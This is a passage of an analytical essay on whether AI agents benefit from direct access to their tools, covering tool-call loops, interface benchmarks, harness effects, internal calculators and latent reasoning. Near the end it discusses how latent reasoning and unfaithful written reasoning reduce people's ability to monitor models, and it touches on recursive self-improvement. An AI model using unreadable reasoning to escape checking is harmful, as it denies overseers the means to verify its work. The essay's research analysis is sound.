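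Bostrom had made a related argument about input in *Superintelligence* (2014). A healthy person doesn't need a cable in her head to get data from the internet, because her eyes already take in millions of bits per second and her visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. The hard part is making sense of the data, so taking in more data would do little for thinking or learning without also upgrading the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up nearly all of the brain. Bostrom thought that anyone who could build a replacement for all of that would already have built a general artificial intelligence.

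Bostrom doubted that an implant could deliver finished ideas instead of raw data, because each brain develops its own way of representing things. A pattern of activity that means something in one brain may mean nothing in another. He allowed that a brain might learn to use an implant over time, as it learns to use its own senses. Jiang similarly argues that a pianist's skill, if copied into someone else, would have to fit that person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

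On the output side, Jiang separates the signals an implant records from what its user means to say. A word may be active in the user's brain because she is about to say it, or because she is reading it or has just decided against it, so she still has to choose what to say. Software that predicts her next word can reduce the number of choices, so implants can bring real gains. But Jiang expects those gains to shrink as choosing takes up more of the time.

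The best results so far with implanted electrodes come from people who have lost the use of their hands or speech. In 2021 a man with a paralysed hand imagined writing letters, and a computer turned the signals from his electrodes into text. In 2023 a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, produced text by trying to speak. Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, talks with family and friends using four arrays of tiny electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech (The New York Times, 2025).

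| Way of producing text | Who | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, implant (2021) | One man with a paralysed hand | 18, at five characters per word |
| Attempted speech, implant (2024) | Casey Harrell | About 32, in conversation |
| Typing on a phone | 37,370 volunteers | 36 |
| Typing on a keyboard | 168,000 volunteers | 51 |
| Attempted speech, implant (2023) | One woman with ALS | 62 |

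The phone figure comes from *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019). The fastest implant in the table is faster than the average typist, but it got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Harrell's system was about half as fast but got more than 97 per cent of words right, which makes it much more useful to him.

Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second, using a method based on the work of the psychologist Paul Fitts. He expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and divided it by the time taken, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface worn as a headband, and 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse. A headband picks up much weaker signals than an implant does.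 Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second with an implant. The task and formula were different, so this doesn't show that he was faster than a mouse user.

These results are very good news for paralysed people, but they can't show whether an implant would make a healthy person think or work faster. None of the text systems in the table comes near the 160 words a minute of ordinary speech. Testing Zheng and Meister's prediction would mean giving someone an implant that is clearly faster than speech and seeing whether they could keep up with it.

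### Tools that become part of the body

The brain also adjusts to a tool in use, so it is too simple to picture the mind and the tool as separate, with a narrow channel between them. In 1996 Iriki and colleagues recorded from neurons in macaques that had learned to pull in food with a rake. The neurons responded both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the monkey used the rake, many of them began to respond to things near the rake too. Cardinali and colleagues (2009) had people pick up objects with a long mechanical grabber. When they then reached with their bare hands, they moved as if their arms had become longer.

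Other senses can adapt as well. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which blind people learned to see, to a limited extent, through a camera that conveyed its image as touch on their backs.

A practised user therefore doesn't have to work out each movement of a tool. She decides to pick up the cup, and the unconscious control of movement that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski emphasise guides the grabber. The same presumably goes for a fast typist, who thinks of words rather than keys. This makes the connection between user and tool closer than typing speeds suggest, but only for handling the tool. Learning to type without thinking about the keys doesn't make a programmer any better at understanding the code on her screen.

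### The two claims in premise 1

Human senses and hands are slow channels for using tools, but a faster channel helps only a user who can keep up with it. People read about as fast as they can understand, and programmers spend little of their time typing, so most of what slows them down would remain even if the channel were perfect. A keyboard and screen would, however, seriously handicap an AI that could understand text thousands of times faster than a person.

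The argument depends mostly on its claim about the brain, where most of the human limit seems to lie. That claim is too strong, because people change their brains when they learn. Xie and Alanwar report that learning to read creates an area of the brain that specialises in written words and alters even the earliest stage of visual processing in the cortex, and that most of these changes also occur in people who learn as adults. But these changes take long practice, and the learner can't choose which connections to change, undo a change that turns out badly or copy the result into someone else's head.

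A more defensible version of the claim is that people can train their brains but can't edit them.

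## How current AI agents call their tools

Premise 2 of the argument is that an AI system can read, change and run its tools directly. In current agents, however, the model normally has to output requests for these actions, which the scaffold carries out.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test is failing in a codebase with thousands of files. The steps below follow Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which covers the company's Claude models. Other agents work in much the same way.

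1. The scaffold sends the model the developer's question and a written description of each tool. One description might explain that a tool runs a command and returns what the command prints.
2. The model writes a request, one token at a time, that names the tool and gives the command for running the tests. Then it stops.
3. The scaffold runs the command. The model does nothing while the tests run.
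4. The scaffold adds the printed output to the conversation. If the tests print 30,000 lines, it may keep only the first and last few hundred to save space in the context window.
5. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes its next request. If the name of the failing test was in the lines that the scaffold cut, the model has to ask again, perhaps with a command that prints only the failures.

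The loop continues until the model writes an answer instead of a request. In this case, the model might next search for the function the test calls, open its file, and rerun the test after a change. Each action requires at least one more round trip.

In this process, the model receives a tool's description and result, but never its code. If the code is in a file that the agent can reach, the model can use another tool to open the file and read the code as text. The model only reads and writes text, but the scaffold can run and change software without a screen or keyboard, so premise 2 is true of the agent as a whole.

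Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with a few standard tools, including ones for running commands and editing files. It reports that Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Under the measures of coupling, this counts as reliance. It also complicates the argument, because an agent that invents a better file editor may use it less well than the one it was trained on.

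Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Granados (2026) explains that MCP is needed because a model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out. With MCP, a calendar company can provide a small program called a server, which lists the available tools and carries out requests for them. The AI application connects to the server through a component called a client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which every request is self-contained, so the server doesn't have to remember earlier ones. The project's main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). MCP gives agents many more tools, but the model still uses them by reading and writing.

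### A person at a terminal

These steps suggest a strong objection to premise 2. The objection, which is an inference from how tool calls work, is that the model is in the same position as a programmer at a text terminal. She acts only by typing commands, waits for the results, sees only what programs print, and loses sight of lines that scroll off the screen. The model has to open, read and edit its own search program like any other file, and it has no special view of what the program is doing while it runs.

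In some ways the programmer is better off than the model. She remembers what she learned from last month's bugs, whereas the model's weights don't change while it works. She can also watch a test run and stop it when something looks wrong, but in the basic loop the model gets no output until the command has finished. If the objection is right, an AI has roughly the connection to its tools that people have had since the first text terminals, and the history of human tool-building is good evidence about what better tools will do for an AI.

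### Speed, recall and copies

The objection is right about the form of the connection but leaves out its speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured up to 54 tokens per second from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A token of English is about three quarters of a word on average, so:

54 tokens per second × 0.75 words per token × 60 seconds ≈ 2,400 words a minute

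That is almost 50 times the speed of the average typist in the study by Dhakal and colleagues. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, though, because much of what it writes is private reasoning. A programmer can think without typing, so typing speed hardly matters to them. But a model generates its step-by-step reasoning one token at a time, like everything else it writes, so output speed limits how fast it thinks as well as how fast it acts.

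Models read much faster than they write, because they can process a prompt's tokens largely in parallel. Astra's context window holds 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. That is about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read.

Models also recall text within the context window very well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of finding specific items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to 1 million tokens, which no person could match after one reading. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 per cent on the longest texts.

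In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so text that leaves the current window isn't always lost. Astra has to start the search itself, so this resembles Otto's notebook more than Inga's memory. It can also ask the user a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the answer.

A model's clearest advantage over a person may be that a company can run many copies of it at once, each with its own terminal. A hundred copies could search a hundred parts of a codebase for the cause of a failing test. Extra copies would help much less with a job where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

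A fairer comparison for an AI agent is a programmer who types fifty times faster than average and can find almost anything she has read today, but will remember none of it tomorrow unless she writes it down. Her tools would probably develop differently from ours, even if she used the same terminal.

### Commands designed for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether commands that suit people also suit a model. It used GPT-4 Turbo, which is very weak by current standards. With an ordinary Linux terminal and a worked demonstration, the model fixed 11.0 per cent of 300 faults from real software projects.

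The researchers then studied where the model went wrong on other examples and wrote a small set of commands to suit it. A search lists at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the model has to search for something narrower. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. The editor rejects changes that would break the code's syntax, and all but the five most recent tool results shrink to one line each. With these commands the same model fixed 18.0 per cent of the faults. Yang and colleagues also removed or changed the features one at a time:

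| Version | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| All the new commands | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Complete history of tool results | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary terminal | 11.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |

The search that showed one match at a time copied text editors made for people. The model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or its context window, and it did worse than with no special search. People can easily skip what looks irrelevant, but a model has to process every token in its window, and irrelevant text can distract it. This is probably why it also did worse when shown whole files. A difference of three percentage points is only nine faults, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

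These results weaken the comparison with a person, since the model needed different commands. They also show that giving a model more text at once can make it perform worse. Newer models handle long texts much better, so a limit of 100 lines may no longer help. Still, Yang and colleagues got a large improvement without changing the model's weights. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats commands designed for models as a stopgap and proposes that developers redesign software itself for machines to use.

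### Screens and commands

Many programs don't have commands for everything a user can do, so some agents use the screen instead. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model writes what to do next, such as where to click. This is about as indirect as access to software gets, so comparing these agents with agents that use commands tests premise 2. If direct access matters a lot, the agents that use commands should do clearly better.

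*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested screen agents and command agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2 per cent, despite using a newer model, but was more than twice as fast, at 188 seconds per task against 456.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of the command agent's failures and attributed about 94 per cent to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. After they filled these gaps, the agent completed 69.3 per cent of the tasks. They knew what the tests would check when they did this, so the figure is an upper limit on what better commands could achieve.

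In *OpenComputer* (2026), a command agent took 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 and 622 for two screen agents, but both screen agents completed more tasks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) covers 45 phone tasks, such as filtering long lists, that the researchers picked because they suit commands. On these tasks, every command agent beat every screen agent by a wide margin and took about half as many steps.

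Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, came closest to isolating the effect of the interface. They gave the same model the same operations, either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. On four kinds of task, including finding a place in a virtual building and marking objects in a video, the model's scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and it scored higher with the screen on two. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to do equally well with either interface, although one may be more efficient.

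Commands therefore save time more reliably than they raise success rates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the choice between commands and screens as a trade-off, because commands have precise meanings but agents can use many more programs through screens. The difference in success rates should matter less as screen agents improve.

That weakens premise 2 less than it first appears to, because most of these agents used buttons or commands that people had built for them. Zhou and colleagues banned the command agents from editing files directly or writing their own programs to do a task, because they wanted to compare interfaces rather than coding skill. Being able to do those things is a large part of direct access in this argument.

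*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Its 108 long tasks include claiming travel expenses from receipts spread across emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and scored 54.8 per cent with partial credit.

GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen. Their partial scores were nearly equal, at 49.5 and 48.9 per cent. Working mainly through code therefore gave GPT-5.5 no obvious advantage, although one of the models may be better at this kind of work.

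These agents lost track of conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during a task, guessed when they should have asked the user and didn't check their work. Basic clicking and coding were not the main problem for any of them. A faster connection to the computer wouldn't obviously fix any of these failures. Good recall might help, but an agent would also have to notice unprompted that a fact matters, which is harder than finding it on request.

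### Where the time goes

Screen agents have been slow as well as unreliable. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), they needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests small pieces of an interface, successful agents took 3.7 to 21.5 times as long as people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) identifies the model's planning and reflection as the main source of delay.

The best agents are now much faster. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran Astra on 50 tasks from the first version of OSWorld. It scored 90.8 per cent and averaged 90 seconds per task, while a person takes about two minutes on the median task in that version. On a selection of the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, it scored 75.0 per cent and took about 15 minutes per task. These scores give credit for partly finished work, so they don't show that Astra does an hour and a half of human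 work in 15 minutes.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether a quicker connection helps. They cut the time to carry out an action and return a new screenshot from the usual 2 to 3 seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds because the screenshots now arrived before the programs had reacted. In one task, Astra opened the Save As window and got a screenshot that didn't show it yet. It requested another, which came 5.8 seconds later, though waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough.

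A model could presumably learn to time its actions better. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of training with connections of different speeds. For now, a faster connection helps Astra no more than it would help most people.

Astra took 183 seconds per task when it had to stop after each action. Letting it write several actions in one response meant fewer round trips and cut the time to 127 seconds, with the same score. More thinking can also save time by preventing mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, took 492 seconds per task on its low reasoning setting and 268 on medium, because on low it kept repeating actions that hadn't worked.

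### One model, two harnesses

A change of scaffold made a much bigger difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by trying moves. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

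The harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier moves. Astra writes private reasoning before it acts. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a record of recent moves and its own brief notes. A person in the same position would forget after each move why she had made it.

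The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a method called compaction. OpenAI had already tried both settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

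It isn't clear how much each setting contributed. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still improved from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. If it did little private reasoning at that level, keeping the reasoning can't account for most of the gain.

The model's weights were the same at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, so a scaffold can determine how much of a model's ability is visible. Much of the forgetting came from how engineers had set up the scaffold, which weakens the part of the text-interface objection that concerns forgetting. The result also supports counting the scaffold as part of what does the thinking, at least when it controls which earlier thoughts the model can use.

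One harness improved Astra's access to its own earlier work, but neither gave it a faster view of the games or let it read their code. The gap therefore isn't evidence that direct access to tools makes a big difference. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gap may come from taking away something Astra relied on.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The gap between them therefore does not measure progress from one model to the next. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

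Astra also invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules, which let it fit more into the notes that the Standard harness allowed. For example, it wrote "retract10 to2" for a planned move.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, is closer to the tool use in the argument because it let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as a measure of the model and its tools together, and ARC Prize's human testers had no such help. Astra built new tools for each game, so the runs show that it can build tools quickly, but not that its tools helped it build better ones for the next game.

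## Moving data between models and tools without text

A defender of premise 2 could reply that text is just how engineers currently connect models to tools. Two ways around it already exist. A model can write a program that passes data from one tool to another, so most of the data never enters the context window. Engineers can also connect a tool to the numbers inside the model, so the model doesn't have to write a request. Companies sell products that use the first method, but the second is still at the research stage.

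### Letting a program do the fetching

In an ordinary tool call, the result goes into the model's context window first. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that downloads the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting and attaches it to a customer's record. The model reads the transcript from one tool and writes it out for the other, which could add 50,000 tokens, and it may make copying mistakes. A short program could fetch the transcript and pass it directly to the second tool.

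The saving is easiest to see with a large table. Suppose an agent has to find every unpaid order over $10,000 in a spreadsheet of 10,000 orders, and five orders qualify. If each row takes 40 tokens and the program takes 150, the model has to process:

Direct calls: 10,000 rows × 40 tokens = 400,000 tokens

Program: 150 tokens + 5 rows × 40 tokens = 350 tokens

If direct calls return 1,000 rows at a time, the agent also needs ten round trips, and the model has to find the five orders by reading the rows. The program needs one round trip and checks every row exactly. A spreadsheet tool with a built-in filter would work equally well here, but only if its maker had foreseen the need, whereas a program can combine tools in ways their makers did not anticipate.

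*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea, under the name CodeAct, on 17 models that are now very old. The models requested tools in plain text, in JSON (a standard format for structured data) or in Python code. On 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns with code. On a separate test where each task needed only one call, the same model did better with JSON (82.7 per cent) than with code (76.7 per cent). Code therefore probably helped this model by letting it combine calls and store their results.

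Savings on real jobs are smaller than in the spreadsheet example. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that programs cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on one test and from 46.5 to 51.2 per cent on another. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. *Code execution with MCP* reports a much bigger saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that comes from loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs and has little to do with how data moves.

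Claude for Excel uses programmatic tool calling to edit spreadsheets with thousands of rows. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing programmatic tool calling on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the method on Amazon's AI service.

The drawback is that the model receives only what the program prints. If some orders in the spreadsheet say "not paid" instead of "unpaid", the program will skip them and the list of five will still look complete. A model that read every row might have caught these orders. Anthropic therefore considers the method less useful when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

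Programmers also work this way, writing a script, running it and reading what it prints. Anthropic itself describes the method as applying established solutions from software engineering. In *Code execution with MCP*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents at all, because ordinary command-line programs and code libraries did the same job better. So a model using this first way around the text channel is still comparable to a person at a terminal. It writes scripts much faster but is connected to its tools in the same way.

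### Programs that call the model

A programmer can't easily put her own judgement in a script. Suppose the task is to find every order where the customer's note contains a complaint. A search for the word "complaint" would miss "this is the third time I've asked", so someone has to read all 10,000 notes. A program can have copies of the model do this.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a scaffold that keeps the user's text in a running Python session, outside the model's context window. The model starts with only the length of the text, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that looks at parts of the text, splits it up and sends the pieces to another model. Only a shortened version of the code's printed output returns to the context window. The model can also assemble its answer in the Python session,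 so the answer can be longer than the model could write directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini to read the pieces. One task was to answer questions from 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another was to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token text and combine the results. The hardest was to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text. The scores are out of 100.

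| Method | 1,000 documents | Every entry | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising when the window fills up | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| New scaffold, no calls to another model | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| New scaffold with calls to another model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the documents, most of the benefit came from keeping the text outside the context window, since an ordinary coding agent did just as well when it had the documents in a file. Calls to another model helped more when the task required judging every entry. On the pairs, GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing even though the 32,000 tokens fit easily into its window, so having all the data in the window was evidently not enough. The new scaffold cost about twice as much on this task, averaging 33 cents a question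 against 16.

The method can also make a model worse. On a test of long reasoning problems, the scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6. The model could call copies of a model any number of times, but it often failed to give them useful instructions. Training may help, since a small model improved by a median of 28 per cent after training on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks.

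A manager can also divide a job among a hundred assistants, but she can't hire them for just a few seconds each. A program can run copies of a model for that long from inside a loop. This advantage for AI comes more from the low cost of running copies than from a closer connection between a model and its tools.

### A calculator inside the network

To produce each token, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. A tool connected to the hidden states could take its input directly from them.

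In principle, this connection could carry far more than text. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, works with Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about 248,000 possible tokens, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers, which typically take 16 bits each:

One token: log₂ 248,000 ≈ 18 bits

One hidden state: 2,560 × 16 bits = 40,960 bits

The second figure is an upper limit, like the figure for the cells of the eye, and the useful information in a hidden state may be a small fraction of it.

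Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, connected a calculator to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Given a question such as "What is 324 times 87332?", the system works like this:

1. The calculator does nothing until the user's question is complete, because the model can't know which calculation it needs before then.
2. A small trained network examines the hidden states for the question, just after one of the model's first layers. It extracts the two numbers, digit by digit, and the operation.
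3. Ordinary calculator code, running on the same chip as the model, multiplies the numbers exactly. Training doesn't change this part.
4. A second small network turns the digits of the result into changes to the hidden states from which the model writes its answer. It also learns how strongly to change each one, so it can leave them alone when the question isn't about arithmetic.

The model then writes 28295568 without requesting a tool or writing out the steps. The system answered 98 to 99 per cent of questions correctly on a standard test with numbers of up to five digits. An ordinary trained add-on of the same size did far worse, so the gain seems to come from the calculator itself.

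Training was the hard part because a network normally learns by working backwards from an error to find how each weight contributed to it, which is impossible through a calculator that only accepts definite digits. Dietz and Klakow therefore had to label every training example with the calculation it needed. Training took two to four days with 10,000 examples. Their method added 17 million weights to a model of 8 billion and left the original weights unchanged.

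Sah avoids training altogether by working out the necessary weights mathematically. The main obstacle is that the model rescales its hidden states at every layer by a factor that varies more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might turn into 0.7 or 70. Sah's solution is to store each value *x* next to a known reference value *r*. The model multiplies both by the same unknown factor *λ*, and the added circuit recovers their ratio:

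*λx* / *λr* = *x* / *r*

The circuits sit in extra space that Sah adds to each hidden state. With them, Qwen 3.5 4B got 100 per cent and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B got 99.17 per cent on sums, differences and products involving numbers of up to six digits. After ordinary training on 12,800 examples, the same models got 61.7 and 42.2 per cent. These results come from one independent researcher, but they suggest that an exact tool can become part of a model's weights without any training examples.

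### Computers and story writers inside models

Other researchers have put more general tools inside networks. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes work at the company Percepta on a network that runs programs. According to *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference*, it can run ordinary C code for millions of steps, at more than 30,000 tokens a second on a standard processor. But *Loom* (2026) describes a network with only seven layers and hidden states of 36 numbers, tiny compared with a language model. The network needs no external tool, but it produces much more text because it writes out a record of the program's execution token by token.

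Percepta's engineers built the ability to run programs into the network's weights. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports that a network can also learn this ability from examples. After training on randomly generated programs in a small language similar to Python, a standard network got every token correct when running human-written programs. It can run only programs in that language, and its context window limits how long they can run.

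In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) put a whole language model inside another one. They converted a small story generator into 40 layers and added them to a 24-layer version of Qwen. When a user asks for a story, the added layers write it one character at a time, at 85 to 90 characters a second. An earlier system, QwenPU, builds a computer processor into the model's weights and runs a story generator on it, using about 25,000 tokens per character.

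The combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, while the original, with 0.8 billion weights, would need about 1.6 gigabytes at the same precision. Its story generator also predicts text less well than the one in QwenPU. Putting a tool inside a model's weights doesn't guarantee a close connection between them, since this generator still communicates with the rest of the model through text. An ordinary program queries the larger model to determine whether the user wants a story, and the finished text enters the context window as tokens.

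### Thinking without words

A model's written reasoning is also a kind of text channel, from the model back to itself. Normally, the model uses its final hidden state to choose a token, which becomes its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped the token and fed the hidden state directly back in, a method they called Coconut.

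The model had to learn this gradually. It first trained on problems with fully written reasoning. Hao and colleagues then replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on, while the model learned to predict the remaining text. The hidden states only had to help it predict that text, and didn't have to keep the meaning of the steps they replaced.

On a logic test that required finding a path through a web of statements, Coconut gave more correct answers than written reasoning did. Hao and colleagues think this is because a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a word commits the model to one of them. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that this commitment makes precise calculation possible but risks early mistakes.

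The logic test used GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) still used GPT-2, alongside models with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights. One reason for using such small models may be that training must compute the hidden states one after another, which makes the work hard to spread over many chips. It is not known whether Coconut would keep its advantage in a large model that already reasons well in words.

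Models can also pass internal states to each other, and Hao and colleagues cite work on this from 2023. In Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, a trained network converts the internal values one model stored while reading a text into a form a second model can use. This gives the second model more than a written summary would. The converter is needed because the two models' internal values don't match. Bostrom saw the same problem with brain implants, but with models, engineers can record every value in both and train the converter on millions of examples.

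### Sotala's mental modules

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) predicted something like these systems. A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, such as faces or language. Sotala argued that a digital mind could design new modules for itself and might eventually outperform people in any domain, even without faster hardware. Specialised modules are more efficient because they exploit regularities in their problems. He also thought that improving a module that creates other modules would have a disproportionate effect, which is a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement.

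One of his examples was the sense for code that Yudkowsky had suggested. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A mind with a sense for code might similarly recognise two very different programs as the same procedure without working it out.

The calculator in Llama is roughly what Sotala calls a mental module, and it shows that one can be added to an existing network. But Dietz and Klakow designed the calculator, and Sah designed the circuits, without input from the models. These systems also add only exact calculation, which computers could already do, and nothing like a new sense.

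*Program-as-Weights* (2026) comes closer to a module that makes modules. A user describes a task in words, and a "compiler" model produces a small set of weights that makes another model perform it. With these weights, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as a 32-billion-parameter model prompted in the ordinary way. However, the weights run in the smaller model and don't improve the compiler. For Sotala's loop to work, the compiler would have to make modules for itself, including some that made it better at designing modules.

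### Why text may last

Connecting models to tools through text is an engineering choice, but it may last. When a company adds a feature to a tool that agents use through text, it can just change the written description. To make their calculator find square roots, Dietz and Klakow would need new labelled examples and more training. Sah's method needs no training, but the circuits have to fit each model's structure and the way it divides numbers into tokens. For a third model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Sah reports only simple logic circuits. An internal tool, like the training that went into DigiDan, may have to be redone when a better model comes out.

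Internal tools are also narrower. Llama's calculator accepts numbers only up to a fixed length, and each of its training examples needed exactly one calculation. Sah's circuits can't do division. An agent that can write a line of Python avoids these limits, and Sah notes that deployed systems still pause the model and call an outside program when they need exact arithmetic. The time an internal calculator saves matters little if the agent then waits a minute for a test to run. It could matter more if a model used the calculator thousands of times within one chain of reasoning. That might require building the calculator in from the start of training, as Dietz and Klakow propose.

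The most serious drawback is that people may no longer be able to follow what the model is doing, though this varies by method. A program that an agent writes is easy to inspect, and an engineer can read the digits that go into Llama's calculator. Coconut's hidden states are harder to interpret because they aren't meant to correspond to words. Researchers can test which words a hidden state would have produced, but that gives only a partial picture of what it represents.

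Written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. Hao and colleagues cite research showing that a model may write one line of reasoning while internally using another. Written reasoning still gives people something to check, though, and a company that adopted hidden reasoning for a small gain in speed would give up much of that ability to check.

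## What an AI system can read of its own code and weights

Premise 2 is that an AI system can read its tools. Anyone can read a program in the sense of opening its source file and looking at the text, but improving the program requires understanding it well enough to choose a good change. Yudkowsky argued early on that an AI could be much better at this than people are.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex. People evolved to see objects, not programs, so they build programs as if painting one pixel at a time, and he thought this was why programs break so easily. He proposed giving an AI a sensory modality for code, a part of its mind that would turn raw code into things it can think about, as vision turns light into tables and faces. Such an AI might program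 better than people before it matched their general intelligence, because it would be "native to the world of programming".

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a sense with which an AI would perceive code, though not write it. For example, programs often follow a pointer, which is the address of some data in memory, and a program that doesn't check for an empty address may crash. A person finds the missing check by reading line by line and reasoning about what could go wrong. Yudkowsky's AI would notice it directly, as people notice the edge of a knife. It would also perceive larger features, such as how cleanly a program divides into parts. He suggested simulating each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to build a rough picture of what the line does.

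*Sensory modality for code*, a forum post inspired by the 2002 paper, is about how someone might build this. It starts with a camera above a game of robot football. The vision software finds patches of colour, groups them into robots and a ball, and passes on their positions without details such as the robots' texture. The equivalent for code might be to replace a group of lines with a box labelled with what they do, then replace groups of boxes with larger boxes.

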